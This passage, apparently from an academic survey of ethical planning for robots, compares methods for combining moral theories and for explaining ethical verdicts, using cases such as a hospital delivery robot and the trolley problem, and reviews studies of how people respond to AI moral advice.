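| Wait for both hours | 84% | 0% | −8.4 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Wait for one hour, then steal | 70% | 10% | −8.0 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Steal at once | 25% | 25% | −5.0 | 100% | 1.0 |

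If Hal waits and dies, his choice is open to criticism because stealing had a higher expected utility. If he waits and survives, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, his choice is not open to criticism. Stealing is open to criticism whatever happens, because waiting would not have broken the rule. The planner therefore recommends waiting when the two theories are ranked equally.

Many people would think this is the wrong answer, and a longer delay makes it look worse. If the delivery were five hours away, Hal's chance of surviving would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Waiting would have a non-acceptability of about 0.99, which is still below 1.0, so the planner would choose to wait. It would do so for any delay, because the chance of survival never reaches zero. The calculation includes how likely a justified criticism is but not how serious it is, so it rates a certain theft as less acceptable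 than an almost certain death.

Ranking the theories can change the answer. If utility has priority, the planner chooses stealing. But strict priority creates a new problem, because the planner would also choose a theft that improved Hal's chances only slightly.

### Doing the task within a moral limit

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task and the ethics apart. The planner looks for the policy that does the task best among those that satisfy a moral principle ρ:

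maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π) being true.

They argue that changing the task's rewards to include ethics can have unpredictable effects, and that it mixes two things with no common measure. They tested three versions of ρ on a simulated self-driving car. Each is a deliberately simplified form of an ethical theory:

- **Divine command theory:** no action may have any chance of leading to a forbidden state. Here, the forbidden states are driving above the speed limit and, in a stricter setting, driving at the limit when there are many pedestrians.
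- **Prima facie duties:** neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty may not exceed a set tolerance. The car has a duty to drive carefully and a lesser duty not to drive needlessly slowly.
- **Virtue ethics:** the car may do only what a moral exemplar has done in the same state.

All three can be written as linear constraints, so standard linear programming can find the best policy. Svegliato and colleagues measured the "price of morality", the largest difference in task value, over all states, between the best policy with the constraint and the best without it. Task value reflects travel time. The table gives the loss on three journeys as a percentage of the unconstrained policy's value.

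| Moral limit | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| No speeding, and slow down near crowds | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Imitate cautious drivers who also avoid highways and busy places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

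The rows for slowing down near crowds and imitating cautious drivers are identical, and both constraints lead to the same speeds, although one represents divine commands and the other virtue. The modeller's inputs matter more here than the theory a constraint is named after.

Reporting how much loss a moral rule adds shows an organisation the rule's effect before the system goes into service. Avoiding highways and busy places nearly doubles the loss on the first journey and more than quadruples it on the second, but adds little on the third. A hospital could similarly calculate how many minutes a rule about sleeping wards would add to each delivery.

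The tolerance is harder to defend. It limits an average, so a policy could meet a limit of one violation per trip by committing ten violations on one trip in ten and none on the others. The planner also commits violations because the tolerance permits them. With a tolerance of 9, the best policy sometimes speeds on the first road when there are few pedestrians, and drives at the normal speed limit there even when there are many.

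The best policy under a tolerance may also be random. If theft carried a penalty of 1 and the tolerance were 0.5, a planner maximising Hal's chance of survival would in effect toss a coin to decide whether to steal. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies from their 2025 model, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to build the same moral requirements into the car in two ways. When the experts defined duties and a tolerance, all the resulting policies met the requirements and were as fast as the requirements allowed. When the experts changed the rewards instead, most policies were either too aggressive or slower than necessary. Defining duties and a tolerance took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the rewards. This supports separating the task from the ethics,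 but the sample was very small, and the requirements may have favored the duties method because they included a limit on expected violations, which that method expresses directly.

If no policy satisfies the principle, the planner returns nothing, and Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the system. Kolker and colleagues think retrospection has an advantage here because it always finds a least bad policy. They are probably right about a robot that has to act at once, but when a planner advises a person, reporting that every option breaks a rule may be more useful than recommending one and hiding the conflict.

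### When other agents affect the outcome

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from other agents, and nobody can attach a probability to what they will do. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi and colleagues extend their ranked temporal-logic values to several agents who share the same values. If one central planner controls everyone, it can compare joint plans in the same way as plans for a single agent. If each agent plans alone, its plan can lead to many different outcomes, and the paper considers three ways to judge it:

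- **Optimistic:** compare the best outcome that each plan could lead to.
- **Pessimistic:** compare the worst outcome that each plan could lead to.
- **Responsibility-based:** ask which broken values the agent could be blamed for.

In a small game from the paper, several agents share a bin, and the only value is that somebody empties it. One agent, a robot, can empty the bin or do nothing.

| | Robot empties the bin | Robot does nothing |
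|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | bin emptied | bin emptied by someone else |
| Worst outcome | bin emptied | bin still full |
| Blame | none | passive |

An optimistic robot has no reason to empty the bin, because the best outcomes are the same whether or not it does. A pessimistic robot would empty it. But pessimism fails in another game, where a robot shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth, and one of the values is that nobody takes a toy from anyone else. In the worst case, Adam blocks everything the robot tries to do while Beth takes toys, so all the robot's plans look equally bad, including those in which it takes toys itself.

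Grandi and colleagues define two kinds of responsibility, which distinguish the plans in both games. An agent is passively blameworthy for the violation of a value if it could have prevented the violation by acting differently while the others acted as they did. It is actively blameworthy if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the others do, and the violation was avoidable at the start. A robot that ignores the bin could be passively blameworthy for leaving it full. A robot that takes a toy from a child is blameworthy in both senses, but one that takes nothing is not blameworthy even if Beth takes a toy.

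This gives agents a reason to do their share, but the definition of passive blame is very broad. It applies if any combination of other people's actions, however unlikely, would lead to a violation the agent could have prevented. A hospital robot could be passively blameworthy for leaving a corridor in which a visitor might later fall. Probabilities would help exclude remote cases like this, but the model has none. In the model, the result of every action is certain and all agents have full information. Grandi and colleagues do not define a complete ranking of plans by blame, so a planner would still need a rule for choosing between two plans that each carry some blame.

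Individual plans also take far more computation to judge than joint plans, because the program may have to consider everything the other agents could do. Comparing two joint plans is still quick, but comparing two individual plans optimistically or pessimistically is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether an agent is blameworthy.

### Can moral theories share one scale?

The most direct way to combine theories is to give each a weight and add up their scores. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) describe the standard form of this approach. Each theory t gives an action a a "choiceworthiness" t(a), and each theory has a credence c(t), which represents either how confident someone is in the theory or how many people support it. The credences add up to 1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

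Σ c(t) × t(a), summed over all the theories.

Moral theories are difficult to combine because their utilities have no fixed scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by Ecoffet and Lehman, explains that multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves its preferences unchanged. A death could therefore be worth −10 or −1,000. The choice makes no difference within one theory, but it can decide the result when a program adds utilities from different theories.

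In Hal's case, suppose each theory has a credence of 0.5 and the rule against stealing gives theft a score of −k. Waiting then scores 0.5 × (−8.4) = −4.2, and stealing at once scores 0.5 × (−5 − k). Stealing scores higher only if k is below 3.4, but neither theory determines k. If the rule is absolute and k is a million, stealing loses even when the credence in that theory is only 1%. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with such low credence decides the outcome.

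Ecoffet and Lehman use voting instead, giving each theory a limited budget of votes, which restricts how much influence a theory can gain from large numbers. Kolker and colleagues (2023) object that the method has trouble comparing theories that give scores with theories that only permit or forbid.

A strict ranking needs no common scale, but probabilities make it extreme. A planner that ranks a duty first would give up any amount of a lower value to reduce the chance of breaking that duty from 0.02% to 0.01%. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, a set of 98 simulated dilemmas for testing agents, approximate a ranking with very unequal weights. In one dilemma, an agent can do nothing, so that a trolley kills five people, flip a switch so that it kills three, or push one person to his death to save the five. If avoiding personal harm ranks above minimising deaths, the weights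 are 200 and 1, and the options score as follows:

- doing nothing: (200 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 201 = 0.995
- flipping the switch: (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / 201 = 0.997
- pushing the person: (200 × 0 + 1 × 0.8) / 201 = 0.004

The order is as intended, but two additional deaths change the score by only 0.002, which anyone comparing agents by this number alone could easily miss. The weights soften the ranking for small risks, because some differences in deaths can now outweigh a change of less than half a percentage point in the chance of pushing someone.

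Szabo and Modgil argue that the weight given to each moral theory should also depend on the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a large stock of insulin in another. The country is under blockade, and saving the insulin might save more lives, but only if the blockade continues, which the robot has little time to predict. They lower the credence in utilitarianism for the insulin room, where the theory's estimate is unreliable, and leave it unchanged for the patient's room.

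If credences in the theories can differ between options, the robot can choose an option that both theories rank lower. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the duty-based theory scores the insulin room at 2 and the patient's room at 1, while utilitarianism scores them at 10 and 9. With equal credences, the insulin room scores 6 and the patient's room scores 5. But if the credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.1 for the insulin room only, that room scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, and the robot saves the patient.

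This breaks the weak Pareto principle, which requires an overall ranking to put one action above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups with unequal weights reverses a pattern that holds in every group. They are right that a robot should not rely on a rushed prediction. But it would be better to correct the prediction itself, for example by lowering utilitarianism's score for the insulin room to account for the possibility that the blockade ends. The robot would then never act against a ranking that all its theories share.

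Retrospection avoids part of the problem. It never adds a duty to a utility, so multiplying every utility by 100 leaves Hal's result the same. Adding a second copy of the same theory also changes nothing, since it defeats only arguments that the first copy has already defeated. Under weighted addition, a second copy with its own credence would increase that theory's influence. But retrospection still reduces everything to one number, the probability of a justified criticism, which treats every criticism as equally serious. Hal's planner has no way to weigh theft against death, so it gives the wrong answer when the delivery is five hours away.

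### Who chooses the theories?

The choice of theories can matter as much as the method for combining them. Suppose Hal's case includes a third theory that forbids doing nothing while a person is in danger, a rule most people would accept. Waiting is now certain to break a rule, so its non-acceptability rises from 0.84 to 1.0. All three policies then tie, and retrospection no longer gives any reason to choose between them.

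Kolker and colleagues leave the choice to "stakeholders", meaning the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system before use. These groups may disagree. For example, a hospital's owners might want to leave out a theory that makes deliveries slower, even if patients insist on it. Svegliato and colleagues suggest resolving such conflicts by requiring a policy to satisfy every group's moral principle. This gives each group a veto, so adding groups makes it more likely that no policy is acceptable to all of them.

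Using the public's credences seems more democratic, but Szabo and Modgil point out that researchers usually collect these judgements with scenarios that leave out the details of real situations. They think their firefighting robot should follow the duty-based theory even if most people prefer utilitarianism, because the robot can't predict consequences well enough in a fire. Someone then has to decide when the majority's view does not apply, and that person has more influence over the robot than anyone the researchers surveyed.

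Developers also have a reason to favor certain moral theories, because some are much easier to program than others. Svegliato and colleagues warn them not to choose an ethical system for that reason. Their three frameworks all lead to linear constraints, the easiest kind to solve, and they left utilitarianism and Kantian ethics to future work.

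## Can a planner explain its ethical verdict to the person who decides?

If a program labels a hospital robot's route through the ward "impermissible" without giving a reason, a nurse doesn't know what is wrong with it or what to do instead. The plan might wake patients, involve a lie or fall slightly short of a better outcome, and each problem calls for a different response. "Permissible" is no more helpful without a reason. In the lever case, do-no-harm permits a bystander to let five people die because the bystander doesn't cause their deaths, and someone who knew that reason might reject the verdict.

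A useful explanation includes the principle applied, the action or fact that decided the verdict, and an alternative. For the hospital robot, it could read: "Under the do-no-harm principle, this plan is impermissible because entering the ward wakes the patients. The corridor route takes three more steps and wakes nobody." The nurse can then decide whether she accepts the principle, check whether the patients are asleep, and judge whether the delay matters.

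Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020) suggest in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* that this need for explanation sets ethical planning apart. Most methods turn ethical rules into utilities or preferences, which planners could already handle.

### Extracting the reason from the principle

*Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) presents a program that finds the deciding fact automatically. The program represents an ethical principle as a logical formula, and an action is permissible if the formula is true in the situation. The whole formula would explain any verdict but is too long to be helpful. Even for a lever case with one person on each track, the do-no-harm formula contains eight basic statements, such as "the death of person 2 is bad" and "pulling the lever causes the death of person 2".

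The program therefore looks for two kinds of reason:

- A **sufficient reason** is a smallest possible set of true statements that guarantees the verdict.
- A **necessary reason** is a condition without which the verdict would have been different.

In this lever case, the sufficient reason for forbidding the pull is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two claims is also a necessary reason.

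The distinction matters most when a plan has several faults. Suppose a care robot plans to greet a patient, lie to him about his medicine and read his private letters. Under the deontological principle, lying and reading the letters are each a sufficient reason to forbid the plan. If the program reported only the lie, the nurse could remove it and find that the plan was still impermissible. The necessary reason is that the plan contains at least one of the two bad actions, so she has to remove both. Krarup and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to extend the method from single actions to plans.

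For short explanations, Lindner and Möllney suggest using a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, such as "pulling the lever causes the death of person 2". Such a reason doesn't always exist. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary.

A logically correct reason can also sound strange. For example, one sufficient reason the program generates for permitting the bystander to do nothing is that doing nothing causes neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2. Nobody would object to causing someone's survival, but the formula also covers the possibility that survival is bad.

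Lindner and Möllney note that a listener who doesn't know the principle may ask why causing a death makes an action impermissible. They also doubt that principles always supply the right kind of reason. In the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital, "because visiting is not bad" would be a poor explanation for the visit. This matters less for a planner that advises a nurse, because she wants to know whether a plan is acceptable, not whether the robot cares about her patients. Speed could be a greater obstacle. Explaining a verdict under double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, because the program lists every smallest sufficient reason and their number can grow exponentially.

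### Tracing a verdict through rules

Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru propose a different technique. In answer set programming, a modeller describes a problem as logical rules, and a program called a solver finds sets of statements that satisfy the rules and follow from them. Each "answer set" is a solution, so in planning, each one describes a plan.

In their example, a self-driving car has to take its passengers to a hospital by a slow side road or a fast highway. The highway has a toll gate where the car must identify itself. The car is fined if it gives its real identity, but it can avoid the fine by lying. Reaching the hospital is worth 10, using the highway 5, a fine −6 and a lie −2.

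| Plan | Total value | Breaks the rule against lying |
|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | no |
| Highway, real identity | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 | no |
| Highway, false identity | 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 | yes |

The plan with the best total involves lying, so the car takes the side road only if a rule forbids lying. A passenger who asks why the car took the slower side road therefore needs to hear both that the car may not lie and that the fine would outweigh the benefit of taking the highway.

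Existing tools can draw a graph that traces a statement in an answer set back through the rules that produced it. In the code that Jedwabny and colleagues present, an action is forbidden if another possible action has a higher utility. At the toll gate, giving the real identity has a utility of −6 and giving a false one has a utility of −2, so this rule forbids the honest answer. A graph would show this comparison, and a developer might then reconsider the numbers. But the graph would explain only that step, because the rule compares single actions by their direct effects.

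Tracing can also reveal that a verdict depends on the absence of a prohibition. The code permits any possible action unless it can show that the action is forbidden. A graph would show the user that "permitted" means only that no rule in the program forbids the action.

The proposal still lacks evidence. Jedwabny and colleagues did not test the graphs on users, and they illustrated them with an abstract program of four rules rather than a moral verdict.

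### Asking why the plan isn't different

Krarup, Krivic, Lindner and Long argued in 2020 that judging a plan is not enough, because a user may have an idea for a more ethical plan but no way to evaluate it. Their system plans again with the change the user suggests and produces contrastive explanations, which answer questions of the form "Why A rather than B?" Reasons and graphs also explain a verdict, but they don't give the user another plan.

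Their 2022 paper works through the lever case. A railway conductor uses a planner that follows do-no-harm, and it recommends leaving the lever alone. The conductor doesn't understand why it would let five people die to spare one. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The conductor asks why the plan leaves the lever alone rather than pulling it, and selects do-no-harm as the principle to apply.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint on the planning model. A new plan must pull the lever and satisfy do-no-harm.
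3. The planner searches for such a plan and finds none, because pulling the lever always causes the man's death. The system drops the ethical requirement but keeps the pull, and the planner returns the plan "pull the lever".
4. The system judges both plans under do-no-harm and extracts the necessary reason for each verdict.
5. It reports the difference. Leaving the lever alone is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, while pulling it is impermissible because it causes the one.
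6. The conductor can accept this answer or ask again, with a different suggestion or principle.

The second search in step 3 is valuable because "no solution" would not have told the conductor what was wrong with pulling the lever.

The questions can only be about including an action, leaving one out or changing the order of actions. A nurse could ask why the robot doesn't take the corridor, but not why it doesn't wake fewer patients.

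The ethical half of the constraint depends on the principle. For the deontological principle, the system deletes every bad action from the model. For do-no-harm, it adds a record of which possible harms an action has caused, and the planner may not finish while any harm caused by an action remains. For utilitarianism, it tries combinations of facts from highest to lowest value until it finds one the planner can reach, which could be very slow in a large model.

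These ethical constraints also work without a suggestion from the user, so a hospital system could search for a permissible plan and offer the corridor route before the nurse thought of it.

In the 2022 example, the conductor is still unsatisfied and repeats the question under utilitarianism. The system answers that leaving the lever alone is permissible under do-no-harm, and that pulling it is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees and decides to pull the lever.

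This second answer is misleading because it applies a different principle to each plan. It omits that do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever and that utilitarianism forbids leaving it alone. A user who already prefers a plan could keep changing the principle until one permits it. Reporting both plans under both principles would make the disagreement clear. An organisation could also decide in advance which principles its staff may use.

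### Could people predict the robot's verdicts?

For the 2022 paper, Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations in an online study. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of 245 after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the lever case and a robot's judgement of it, with an explanation based on the deontological principle, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Some explanations covered only pulling the lever, while others also covered leaving it alone. This made six groups of 37 to 44 people.

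Participants then read the footbridge case and predicted the robot's judgement by rating four verdicts on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The verdicts were that pushing the man is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, and that neither is.

People who had read a utilitarian explanation rated "pushing is ethical" higher and "refraining is ethical" lower than people who had read either of the other explanations. The most informative comparison is between the deontological and utilitarian groups that read only about pulling the lever. Both groups read that pulling was permissible, and only the reason differed. They still made significantly different predictions about the footbridge, so the reason must have influenced them, and not just the verdict.

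Describing the alternative as well tended to strengthen the effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out the contrast for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information.

Some of the predictions also shifted in the wrong direction. The deontological principle and do-no-harm both permit refraining on the footbridge, so the verdict "neither is ethical" is incorrect under both. But in three of four comparisons, people who had read explanations based on these principles rated that verdict significantly more likely than the utilitarian group did.

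The study tested whether participants could predict what a robot would conclude, not whether explanations lead to better decisions. A nurse who can predict the robot's conclusion may still approve a bad plan. No group saw a verdict without a reason, so the study can't show how much an explanation adds. Participants also read a fixed text about one action and couldn't ask questions, so the six-step exchange remains untested. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to longer plans or to principles with several conditions, such as double effect.

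### Does an explanation inform or persuade?

A fluent explanation may make a verdict more convincing without helping anyone judge whether it is right. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this concern from an experiment with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas. Some participants first heard answers that they believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had recorded. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against generally accepted moral norms. Participants conformed significantly more when the answers included a sentence or two citing an ethical principle. In that case, they conformed about as much as another group did to a unanimous human majority.

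One recorded justification was that, under the principle of double effect, permissibility depends on intent rather than outcome. This is wrong because the principle also requires weighing the outcome. Naming a principle may therefore make a bad argument seem authoritative, although the experiment did not test that justification separately.

The result calls for caution because the groups were small and the description of the main measure is confusing. Venerina and colleagues measured how far answers were from a baseline taken from people who received no advice, but they interpreted a smaller distance as more conformity.

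A larger experiment found that giving reasons for advice made no difference to its effect on moral judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) analysed answers from 1,269 people who read advice about the footbridge case before judging it. The table shows how many thought pushing the man was right after reading advice from ChatGPT.

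| Advice from ChatGPT | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 70% | 77% |
| Do not push him | 27% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect, but the argument had no significant effect. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a "moral advisor". They conclude that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that offers a way out. The experiment took place in May 2023, so it may not reflect how people respond to chatbots now. But it suggests that a bare verdict is no safer, since people follow it just as readily.

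Explanations can still teach people to choose better on their own. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 628 people who were asked to choose suitable exercises for fictional characters. Some saw explanations that compared the AI system's choice with the one people would probably make. When this group later worked without help, they chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had no AI support.

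However, people followed wrong suggestions in 58% of cases with either kind of explanation. This may be partly because, whenever the system was wrong, the alternative it showed was even worse. When the explanation instead addressed a choice the person had already made, the later score was 43%, not significantly better than with one-sided explanations. That version is closest to the method of Krarup and colleagues, in which the user supplies the alternative.

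Wording a planner's explanations more naturally does not necessarily lead to better plans. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon that was too short for every activity. They could ask why a plan left out an activity or what they would have to give up to include it. One group received answers from fixed templates, and the other could talk to a language model that put the planner's formal explanations into words. The second group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but its plans averaged 20.8 out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 for the first group.

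People who asked the language model more questions tended to make better plans, although this may be because more diligent people do both. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the model's summaries were correct. In an ethical explanation, a small change in wording could matter a great deal, for example if a summary changed "this plan passes do-no-harm" to "this plan is harmless". A system that uses a language model should therefore display the extracted reason next to the summary.

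People can also value an adviser's reasons without wanting its verdict. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40% of choices went to the one that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, a larger share than either of the others received. For new tasks, participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, and in 38% when it would act for them. Park and colleagues measured these preferences but did not measure whether anyone decided better.

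If people follow a verdict whether or not it comes with a reason, a planner advising a nurse could give her the reasons without a verdict. It would report that the ward route wakes the patients and that the corridor takes three more steps, and she would decide which matters more that night. None of these experiments tested that design on ethical choices between plans.

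## Where do the model and its moral values come from?

A planner can report that the ward route wakes the patients only if somebody has included their sleep in the planning model, and it can count waking them as a harm only if somebody has given that a negative value. Every check described so far depends on these two decisions.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is holding a knife when it is told, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot can lay the knife on a table, where the child can reach it, or shut it in a drawer. Both plans achieve the goal of putting the knife down. The accompanying table applies do-no-harm to both plans, using three invented versions of the model.

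| What the modeller wrote about the child | Knife on the table | Knife in the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | permitted | permitted |
| "Child can reach knife", with a value of 0 | permitted | permitted |
| "Child can reach knife", with a value of −1 | forbidden | permitted |

In the first version, the model contains no fact that could count as a harm. Neither more computing time nor any other principle that judges outcomes would help. In the second, the program infers that the child can reach the knife, but none of its moral values count against this.

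Under the utilitarian principle, the size of a value matters as well as its sign. Suppose the modeller assigns 2 to the cook having the knife within reach on the table and −1 to the child having access to it. The table plan then scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the drawer plan scores 0, so the principle permits only the table plan. If the modeller changes −1 to −3, the table plan scores −1 and the principle permits only the drawer plan.

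In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found the same dependence in other systems. HERA, a program by Lindner and others that applies several ethical principles, needs a person to build its causal models beforehand and can't revise them when circumstances change. Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot a version of Asimov's laws by attaching a penalty to each kind of violation, with the largest penalty for harm to humans. Nallur warns that one typing error in such code could reverse the robot's priorities.

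### Who should set the values?

Unless an organisation arranges otherwise, the developer sets the values by writing the model. Developers know what the program can represent, but they may know little about hospital wards, and they don't have to live with the results.

The values in most early systems therefore came from an existing authority. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys several of these systems. An "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons applied the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In an aircraft study, the agent Ethan took account of the rules of the air. The program GenEth learned from professional ethicists, who judged which of two actions was better in a series of invented cases. It scored each action on features such as privacy and patient safety, then used the ethicists' answers to work out which differences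 in score should make one action preferable to another. For example, it might learn to accept a large loss of privacy in return for a small gain in safety.

Anyone who borrows an authority's rules still has much to decide. Dennis and Fisher point out that there is no consensus on the key moral values or on how to decide between competing rules. It is also unclear what should count as a single value. When researchers connected GenEth to a simulated care robot, its features ranged from "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, to "good".

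Domain experts can at least say what matters in their own field. Nallur suggests developing separate ethics for separate domains, since people don't expect the same behaviour from a car as from a care robot. He describes an early medical advice program that derived its rules from training cases and was meant to produce rules that biomedical ethicists would accept. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, though the nurse could ignore it. Its developers never tested it with users in a real setting. A patient who had thought carefully about refusing might also object that the experts had settled the matter without asking them.

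A third option is to ask the people affected. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where each author replies separately to critics of machine ethics, Adam Poulsen argues that a care robot should adapt its behaviour to each patient's values. He would allow this only in situations that people have fixed in advance, because he sees no absolute moral truths for the robot to rely on. This works well when a choice affects one patient, such as how often a robot should start a conversation, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one patient's need for medicine against a whole ward's need for sleep.

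Regulators could set common limits. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* (Herzog, 2021) considers a rule that automated assistants must follow democratically approved moral norms. Herzog doubts that anyone could enforce it, because it is often hard to tell when a decision has a moral side, and because companies selling these assistants would be under pressure to covertly build in their clients' own values, for example by training an assistant to copy a chief executive's moral views. A moral valuation is easier to inspect than a trained assistant because an inspector can read the numbers, but the inspector would still have to notice which facts the valuation leaves out.

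No single group has all the necessary knowledge. Nurses know that a robot in the ward wakes people, patients know how much they mind, and the developer knows whether the action "enter ward" has that effect in the code. It would make sense for regulators to set a few absolute limits and for a hospital's staff and patients to decide the rest, with a developer showing them how each number changes actual plans.

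### Does the lack of agreement defeat the project?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised the most direct challenge when he argued that building moral machines is pointless because people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) say machine ethicists have not adequately answered this argument, and they add several of their own. They think preventing harm is a matter of safety, which is only a part of ethics. Engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines, such as lawnmowers, by adding guards or restricting where people can use them, rather than by giving the machines moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want companies to stop developing commercial moral machines until machine ethicists give good reasons for building them.

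Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, reply that people should stay involved in decisions where there is no agreement on the ethics. They also think a machine's designers and builders should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. Poulsen's limits on where a robot may make moral choices are another partial answer, because a hospital needs agreement only on the ethics of its own deliveries, not on ethics in general.

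These replies are convincing for a planner that only gives advice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define a moral machine as one that reasons morally without real-time human input, which excludes most advisory planners. They do not object to Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible heart attack, because the operator still makes the decision. A planner that shows a nurse the message "this route wakes the patients" is much like Corti, but it is less like Corti if the message is "this route is impermissible," because it has then already applied a disputed moral theory to the facts.

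The proposal to restrict the context has the same weakness as any hard constraint, since a robot barred from the ward can't go through it even in an emergency.

Herzog's criticism is harder to dismiss for an advisory planner because it is about decision aids. He imagines a "moral calculator" that helps people think through moral questions. Early versions would contain only a limited part of human morality, and employers who wanted faster decisions would encourage staff to accept the output without examining it. Over time, people's moral thinking could narrow to what the calculator covers. For instance, if a planner reported only whether plans satisfied the do-no-harm principle, a hospital's staff might stop asking whether a plan was fair.

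This is a thought experiment, and Herzog acknowledges that such risks are speculative, but the evidence that people over-rely on automated advice makes the scenario plausible. He does not oppose the research itself, as long as researchers document the limits of their methods. He also finds part of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's case unsatisfactory, namely their appeal to doubts about whether objective moral truths exist or whether people can know them. Herzog replies that these doubts don't rule out machines helping people understand their own morality.

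### Principles2Plan

Even when people agree on a principle, somebody has to turn it into rules for a particular problem. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, give the example of a self-driving car. An unauthorised shortcut may be justified if a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not on a leisure trip, although the same principle applies to both. Writing such rules by hand takes a lot of work, so their prototype has a language model draft them and a person correct them:

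1. The user uploads the domain and task files, describes the starting state and any assumptions, and names principles such as privacy or beneficence (doing good). The user also chooses a language model.
2. The language model drafts rules in ordinary language for this problem and explains why it proposed each one. Each rule contains ethical features, such as dishonesty, that count for or against a plan.
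3. The user adds, deletes or rewrites rules, and gives each feature a significance level from 1 to 5.
4. The language model translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for ethical rules. The user can check this code with the rules displayed next to it, and another program then converts it into ordinary PDDL with action costs.
5. The planner Fast Downward produces one plan from the original files and one with the ethical rules. The system shows the two plans side by side.

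For the hospital robot, the last page could show the ward route next to the corridor route, so the user would see that the rule about sleep adds three steps. If the two plans were identical, the user would have to find out whether the original plan already satisfied the rules or the code failed to express them.

Drafting the rules in ordinary language could also expose gaps in the planner's model. For example, a language model might well generate the rule "do not wake sleeping patients" for a hospital whose domain file doesn't mention sleep. The planner couldn't apply that rule, but a careful user would see that the file needs to record which patients are asleep.

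Zhong and colleagues demonstrate the interface but report no study of people using it. They give two results from earlier work on the underlying method, both with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of sentence similarity, and code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional.

Neither figure shows that the rules were morally right. Two sentences can be very similar even if one forbids what the other allows, and code can run without errors while expressing the wrong rule. The paper also doesn't explain how the five significance levels become costs. If the levels are simply added together, six minor lapses at level 1 would outweigh one serious lapse at level 5.

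The intended users include domain experts, but the system is designed for people who can read PDDL, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that most domain experts probably can't. A nurse could review the drafted rules on the second page, but she would need help to tell whether the code on the third page matched them, so for now the developer would keep much of the control that the system is supposed to share.

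### When a language model writes the planning model

A language model can draft ethical rules, as in Principles2Plan. It can also write the planning model or the plan itself. A person or program has different things to check in each case.

| The language model writes | What people can inspect | Can a program rerun the plan with actions left out? |
|---|---|---|
| ethical rules | the rules, their code and the planning model | yes |
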